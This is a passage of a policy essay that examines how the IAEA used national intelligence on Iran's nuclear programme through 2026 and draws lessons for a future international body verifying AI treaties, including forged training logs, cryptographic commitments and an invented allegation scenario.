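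In 2011 the Agency reported that one Member State knew of at least one large hemispherical experiment. By 2025 it was stating a stronger version as its own judgement. It had also inspected the site, but too late to see most of what mattered. The inspectors couldn't enter the control bunker in 2020, and Iran later demolished it. The claim about the experiments therefore still depends heavily on photographs and documents whose origin Iran disputes.

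### The comprehensive report of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of undeclared nuclear material in Iran. In the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (31 May 2025), the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and possibly other places had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) reported that some of the activities had used undeclared material.

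The report also returned to a claim that the Agency had left unsettled in 2015. It assessed that in 2003 Iran had made neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian, using uranium metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, and had tested them explosively in scaled-down implosion systems. This assessment supports the 2011 claim about early work on neutron sources, but not the separate claim about a four-year programme from 2006.

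Iran complained that it was hearing some of these allegations for the first time, including the claims about neutron sources and small gas cylinders at Varamin. Iran already knew about the wider inquiry, because the Agency had given it documents and photographs about the sites in 2019. But if Iran is right that these allegations were new, the Agency should have presented them to Iran before publishing its conclusions, as it had done under the Road-map.

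The Agency found no credible indications that Iran was then running an undeclared structured programme. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stressed this finding and noted that US intelligence supported it. It also rejected Iran's argument that the Board had closed all these questions in 2015. It said the Agency was accounting for nuclear material, which didn't require Iran to confess to weapon work. Albright and colleagues thought the Agency's report was too narrow because it never named the AMAD Plan and didn't consider the four sites together with the rest of the archive.

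### Three questions about the 2011 annex

The later evidence answers three separate questions to different degrees: whether Iran had a weapon programme, whether the Agency's documents were genuine, and whether the Agency was right to publish the annex. People who argue about the annex often treat evidence for the first as if it also settled one or both of the others.

The programme very probably existed. The case no longer depends on the alleged studies documents, because inspectors found uranium at undeclared sites, Iran's old nuclear material accounts don't balance, and satellite pictures contradict several of its explanations. This evidence mainly establishes secret nuclear work. The claim that the work was for a weapon depends more on the archive and on the Agency's assessments of Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. A reader who rejects all evidence from Israel could accept that Varamin was an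 undeclared uranium plant and still doubt that senior officials had ordered a bomb.

A real programme makes it more likely that the 2005 documents were genuine, since there would have been real papers to steal. But a forger can write false papers about a real programme, and uranium particles at Varamin can't show who wrote the notes on the letter to Kimia Maadan. A page-by-page comparison of the alleged studies documents with the archive would be more useful. If the archive had the same letters with seals and registration numbers, examiners could test those against undisputed Iranian correspondence. That test would provide much better evidence than a resemblance between two files that both passed through foreign intelligence services.

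Whether the Agency was justified in 2011 depends on what it had then, not on what inspectors found nine years later. It had evidence from more than ten states, its own record of Iran's concealment and a Security Council demand that Iran cooperate. These were good reasons to describe the allegations and press for access. They did less to justify calling the sources independent without explaining how it knew, or leaving out its earlier doubts about the neutron source document. The Agency was also wrong about where an important experiment had taken place. ElBaradei's reluctance to publish and Amano's decision to do so could both have been reasonable on the evidence at the time, even though Iran probably had a weapon programme.

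Later evidence also suggests that the Agency erred in Iran's favour in 2015, when it found no undeclared fuel cycle and treated the missing uranium as a measurement problem. It was cautious then about intelligence it couldn't verify, but it had little chance of finding the plant at Varamin without access to the site.

### The Board's finding and the attacks of June 2025

On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that the Agency could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding issues, according to UN News (2025). On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that the resolution cited undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Diplomats told Reuters that the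 Board would need a second resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council, as it had in 2006.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The strikes lasted from 13 to 24 June (IAEA, 2025), and the United States joined them. They destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. The timing made it easier for Iran to present the Agency's reports as part of the case for war, but it doesn't show that the Board's finding caused the attack, since a campaign of this size takes much longer than a day to prepare.

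### The accusation of serving foreign intelligence

Iran had made that accusation before the attack. In its June note, it warned that the Agency risked becoming a tool for interfering in states' internal affairs, and said that the Agency's assessments of the four sites came entirely from Israeli claims. It also defended withdrawing approval from several experienced inspectors, saying that it couldn't fully trust inspectors from the three European states that had sponsored resolutions against it.

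The Agency has replied mainly by describing its checks. Its reports refer to "all safeguards-relevant information", including samples, satellite images and its own visits. It checked the photographs of Marivan against satellite images and its own visits to the site. In the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, June 2025* (2025), France, Germany and Britain defended its work as "professional, independent and impartial". Their support carries limited weight because they were among the states pressing for action against Iran.

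The samples refute Iran's claim that the assessments came entirely from Israel, but not the narrower complaint that foreign intelligence determined where the Agency looked. Israel could have passed on only the locations that would damage Iran, and the Agency could have reported truthfully on every one. The Agency's answer also doesn't address the concern, which Rauf and Kelley had raised years earlier, that an intelligence service can learn from inspections whether its information was right.

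According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency also reported in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential Agency documents, including questions it meant to ask at coming inspections. In its note, Iran demands the withdrawal of an accusation it calls slander, apparently this one. If the Agency was right, Iran could have prepared its answers and cleared evidence before inspectors arrived. Such a leak would also give governments a reason to share less intelligence with the Agency.

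### Inspectors' access up to December 2026

After the attacks, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged facilities, as Grossi told the Board in November 2025, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. That month the Board asked him to report on Iran's uranium stockpile, including its location and enrichment levels.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June Grossi said that a memorandum between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement.

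Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by November the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect. Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that at the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the four countries were blaming the victim.

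EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American offer of a reward for information on its nuclear programme, citing it along with its security concerns. The offer raises the problem of provenance again, because if a paid informant's report reached the Agency as information from "a Member State", readers of its next assessment wouldn't know that the informant had been paid.

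The same article reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that the Agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks. While it has no inspectors there, the Agency can't take samples to test what governments tell it about Iran.

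## What an AI body relying on national intelligence would face

An international body that verified agreements on AI might often depend on governments' reports as much as the Agency now does in Iran. No such body exists, but since 2025 several groups of researchers have published plans for verifying AI agreements, some of which depend on national intelligence.

### What the plans say about intelligence

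The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs (the computations that produce an AI model) above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². They would also have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus, and a technical body would do most of the checking.

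The draft calls members' own information gathering "a key source of information". The technical body would have no intelligence service of its own, because Scher and colleagues think states already have strong reasons to watch one another. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and signals interception, or to hide activities from them. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and receive asylum.

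A member with credible information could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council could approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right, to inspections that the accused state cannot refuse, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that no state has ever used it. The same paper suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. It also expects intelligence agencies to look for signs of secret projects in chip rentals and hiring, and to use human sources.

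Another provision would make it hard to protect sources. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Japan reported a secret Chinese data centre, China would get the report. Yet Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to keep states' secrets, and they cite the intelligence services' rule against passing on shared information without the originator's permission. In the Iranian case, the United States would not let the Agency give Iran copies of most documents. Other states would probably tell the technical body very little about its two most powerful members.

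Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a case in which the IAEA benefited from states' intelligence. In their article on intelligence, they leave the technical body to set standards for such information and do not explain how it should decide whether a document is genuine.

Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative give intelligence a smaller role in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think it can reveal in broad terms what a rival is investing in chips and power, and help check that declarations are complete, but they doubt it can reliably track every computation in a rival's data centres. Interviews and other methods that depend on people would be quick to set up, but they consider these too unreliable to support an agreement alone. They rely mainly on technical checks inside data centres, and judge that rules on data centre computing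 cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Harack argues in a later essay, *AI Verification* (2026), that such tools could work without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

Whistleblowers could make an AI body less dependent on governments, if they can contact it safely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a state might punish whistleblowers or block or alter their messages. One of their remedies is to have every employee visit the verifiers for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. These ideas build on earlier work, including Baker's 2023 paper on the lessons of nuclear arms control and a 2024 paper by Wasil,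 Berglund and colleagues that covered interviews.

The offer of asylum makes it harder to tell whether an account is independent of national intelligence, a problem that the history of the alleged studies documents illustrates. Under the American institute's draft, individual states would grant asylum. A Chinese engineer who fled to the United States would very likely talk to American intelligence before talking to the AI body. The body would need to know who had questioned the engineer, and what the questioners had said, before treating the account as independent of American reports.

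Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the Agency's tools and found that its strength lies in comparing different streams of information, one of which includes what states volunteer about other states. For AI, she recommends open sources, voluntary disclosures, and outside measurements or inspections, but leaves out states' reports about each other. Even if an AI body followed this recommendation, it would still need a procedure for handling intelligence that a government offered.

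Britain's proposal is much less specific. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The announcement does not mention state intelligence or challenge inspections. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, also focuses on independent checks of how developers train and test their systems. Such checks would help with companies that cooperate, but not with a state hiding a project, because it would not let the experts in.

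### Why an AI file would be easier to forge

The best documentary evidence of a forbidden training run would probably be its log, a computer file that records the model's progress, the speed of the work and any machine faults. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it perfectly or change a number in it, and there may never have been a paper original. The Agency had a similar difficulty with the alleged studies documents, but it could at least ask about stamps, signatures and handwriting.

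An AI body would also have weaker physical evidence. Inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin some 17 years after the alleged plant had stopped work, but chips do not ordinarily keep a lasting record of what they computed. An operator could delete the model and its logs and switch the machines to other work within hours, without the demolition and construction that satellite images showed at Parchin.

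A copy of the forbidden model would be better evidence than a log, because experts could run it and test its abilities. It would prove that somebody had trained such a model, but not who or when. Experts also could not tell from its abilities how much computing went into it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a surprisingly good model might come from a forbidden run or from a better method.

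AI systems can now write long, consistent technical files and the correspondence to go with them. This weakens the argument, which the Agency's supporters made about the Iranian documents, that a file is too long and detailed to be a forgery. A state with its own AI companies could also take a genuine log from one of their models and change the names, dates and machine numbers. The forged log would keep the small irregularities of real measurements.

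The effect on the evidence could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers begin with even odds that a log is genuine, and that a genuine log would pass their tests 90% of the time. If a forgery had only a 5% chance of passing, a log that passed would be genuine with a probability of

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

or 95%. If AI raises the forger's chance to 60%, the result is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60

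or 60%. Longer files and more careful reading would not help much, because the forger could use the same AI systems as the reviewers to find and remove mistakes.

### What outsiders could observe

An AI body would have an advantage the Agency lacked when it investigated weapon design, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of manufacturers. Iran could have done much of its design work with ordinary computers and explosives. Under the American institute's draft, members would submit a register of their chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could count the chips one by one, which is much easier than measuring uranium in drums of mixed waste. Krawec proposes a similar inventory, modelled on the Agency's lists of nuclear material, but rates it hard to introduce because there is no central body to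 demand it.

Satellites and power records can also reveal data centres' heat and electricity use. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large ones are. But agencies can't tell what a data centre is computing just from knowing that it is running. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one, much as Iran's detonators might have been for a bomb or an oil well.

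A forbidden run could also be fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so 1,600 could reach the 10²⁴ limit in the same time. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw little more than a megawatt, which many ordinary buildings could supply. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will also be able to split a run between several sites with little loss of efficiency. Outside observation is therefore most useful against very large projects, and an AI body would need intelligence or whistleblowers most for runs just above the limit.

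Computing allows a kind of record that had no equivalent in the Iranian dispute. A cryptographic commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but if the owner later hands over the file, anyone can confirm that it is the same one. Harack and colleagues want data centres to produce commitments continuously as they work. A state could then answer an accusation with records that it could not have written afterwards. The method would not help with an undeclared data centre, and inspectors would still have to make sure that the equipment recorded the real work.

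### An invented allegation

Suppose the limit of 10²⁴ operations is in force. In March, a state tells the AI body that a rival broke the limit the previous autumn at an undeclared data centre. The state supplies intercepted messages between two engineers and what it says is the training log, which lists 2,000 H100s and 60 days of work. It will not let the rival see any of this.

When the files arrive, the body calculates a cryptographic commitment for each one and records the date, the format and the supplier's conditions. The commitment can reveal later changes to a file, but not changes made before it arrived. The body must also decide whether the conditions leave it enough room to investigate. It accepts them because the supplier agrees to let it ask the accused about the place and the approximate dates.

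Staff then ask the supplier where the material came from. The supplier replies that an insider copied the log. It says it has removed the machine names and the lines giving the model's size and the amount of training text, because only a few people knew those details. The insider had also suggested whose messages to intercept. A dishonest insider could have named accomplices, so the log and the messages are only partly independent. In April an ally of the supplier reports the same training run. When questioned, the ally admits that it learned of the run from the supplier, so the allegation still has only one origin.

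Next, experts from states that supplied nothing examine the log. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the log suggests that the chips worked at 40% of that speed. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total would be

2,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴

This is about four times the limit. The experts would like to check the figure by a second method. A rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. They can't do this calculation because the supplier removed the lines they need. They report that the log is consistent with a run above the limit if the run used all 2,000 chips.

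An AI body might find these experts harder to find than the Agency did. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced work. The companies they count are American or Chinese, so in a dispute between the two countries, many of the best-qualified reviewers would work for a company from one side or the other.

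The body now makes its own checks. Archived satellite images show heat from the building throughout the autumn, and the accused's register lists no chips there. The Council approves a challenge inspection. Inspectors count 2,000 H100s and find that someone has recently erased the disks. The chips prove that the accused failed to declare a cluster, but the erased disks are weak evidence of anything more, because an honest operator might also clear them between jobs.

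The body then sends the accused a written summary that gives the place, the season and the alleged size of the run but leaves out the exact dates, which might identify the insider. The accused replies that the chips were running an existing model for government offices and that it failed to declare them by mistake. It supplies usage records, but it could have written them after the accusation because it never deposited commitments for them. The accused asks to see the log, and the body has to refuse.

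The body publishes its findings with a confidence level for each:

- It has high confidence that the accused kept an undeclared cluster of 2,000 chips, because its inspectors counted them.
- It has high confidence that the cluster was operating in the autumn, because satellite images and the accused's own reply support this.
- It has low confidence that the accused trained a model above the limit, because this depends on material from one state that the accused has not seen.
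- It makes no finding on who ordered the work.

A year later, an engineer from the data centre contacts the body through its whistleblower channel. The engineer's records show that the accused did train a model there, with 20 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb, this took

6 × 20 × 10⁹ × 6.8 × 10¹² ≈ 8.2 × 10²³

operations, which is below the limit. Only 400 of the chips had worked on it, while the rest ran existing models. But the run was still far above 10²² operations, so the accused should have asked for approval.

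The body withdraws its finding that the run broke the limit and replaces it with a finding that the accused trained a model without approval. It also explains the mistake, which the Agency did not do when it changed the location of the Marivan experiment. The body would have found the error a year earlier if it had seen the lines that the supplier removed to protect its source. The original accusation was wrong even though the supplier had not forged anything and the accused had hidden a real violation.

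### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

A recent case shows how governments can vouch for a finding without publishing it. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

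The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The Prime Minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

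Britain's statement adds evidence if its experts checked the mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong whoever supplies it. Martin's article does not describe what they checked, but it makes clear that Britain heard of the discovery from the United States and had not made it independently. Britain also depends on American intelligence, so it had something to lose by contradicting the NSA in public.

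A rival such as China, by contrast, would gain from exposing an American mistake or exaggeration, and would have little reason to endorse a false claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an ally would confirm it 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were mistaken. The ally's confirmation would raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 66%. If a rival would confirm a true claim only 60% of the time but a mistaken one 5% of the time, its confirmation would raise the probability to about 92%. A rival's denial would be much weaker evidence, since it might deny a true claim too. For an AI body, agreement between the United States and China would therefore be far better evidence than agreement between the United States and Britain. But a rival can confirm only what it has seen, and intelligence services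 rarely show their best evidence to rivals.

Some secret discoveries can be proved without revealing the method. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had published two earlier results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK, and the other was a faster attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. A finder who wanted to keep the code secret could instead ask a doubter to choose a key, and then recover it.

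This test may not have been possible in December. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Axios report that the companies thought they would need more computing power for an actual break. In that case, experts would have to examine the method itself. An allegation about a past training run is harder still to prove by testing, because a rival can't repeat the run in someone else's data centre, whereas a mathematical weakness remains for others to find.

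### What stricter rules would cost

The disputes over Iran suggest several rules for an AI body, but each would probably reduce what it learned. Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the Agency when it protected that intelligence better, so rules that expose sources should lead states to share less.

The body could require a minimum number of independent sources. This rule would be useful only if it counted separate origins, since the two governments' reports in the invented case shared one. Suppliers would then have to tell the body enough about their sources for it to judge whether they were independent, and some would refuse. The rule would also exclude some true reports, perhaps including the single state's report of the 2003 explosives experiment, which the Agency later endorsed. A sensible compromise would let the body ask questions or inspect on the basis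 of a single report, but require a second origin or physical evidence before it published a finding of a violation.

The body might also refuse to make any finding on evidence that the accused can't answer. This would have addressed Iran's complaint that it could not keep copies of the documents used against it. Applied strictly, however, the rule would make the states supplying intelligence choose between exposing their agents and withholding what they know. The Agency could not have used the handwritten notes on the letter to Kimia Maadan under this rule.

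A weaker version would require the body to tell the accused state the place, the period and the alleged act, as in the example. The state could use those details to offer records or open a site, but it could not examine a document for signs of forgery. An advocate from a third country might read the secret file and argue the accused state's side, if the supplier trusted the advocate. The body would have to be free to reach a finding even if the accused state refused to reply, because otherwise the state could block a finding by staying silent.

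A sealed provenance record would put suppliers' secrets at less risk. When a state handed over evidence, it would write down how it had obtained the material, who had handled it and what it had changed. The state could keep this record at home and give the AI body only a cryptographic commitment to it. In a serious dispute, a few reviewers could read the record on the supplier's premises and use the commitment to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. The body would hold no copy for spies to steal, which matters because the Agency concluded that Iran had obtained some confidential Agency documents.

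A supplier could still lie at the start, but the seal would make it settle on its story before it knew what other evidence would emerge. Governments that supplied evidence about Iran after the Agency's 2008 briefing were under no such constraint. If a supplier refused to open the record when the time came, the body could lower its confidence in the finding, and it should warn suppliers of this in advance.

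Publishing confidence levels would not expose any source directly, though an accused state might infer from a sudden rise from low to high that someone new had talked. The political problems would be greater, because an accused state would quote "low confidence" as if it had been cleared, and governments that wanted sanctions would press the body for a higher rating. The Agency avoided this pressure by calling its information "overall, credible", but readers argued for years about how much it had meant to claim.

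The word "credible" would matter even more in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft allows a challenge inspection on "credible information". On "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, it allows any member to take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, but the Council reviews each one only after it has begun. A report with a 30% chance of being true could well justify sending inspectors, who can leave if they find nothing, but it would be a very poor reason to bomb a data centre. The treaty would therefore need to require much more confidence for an attack than for an inspection.
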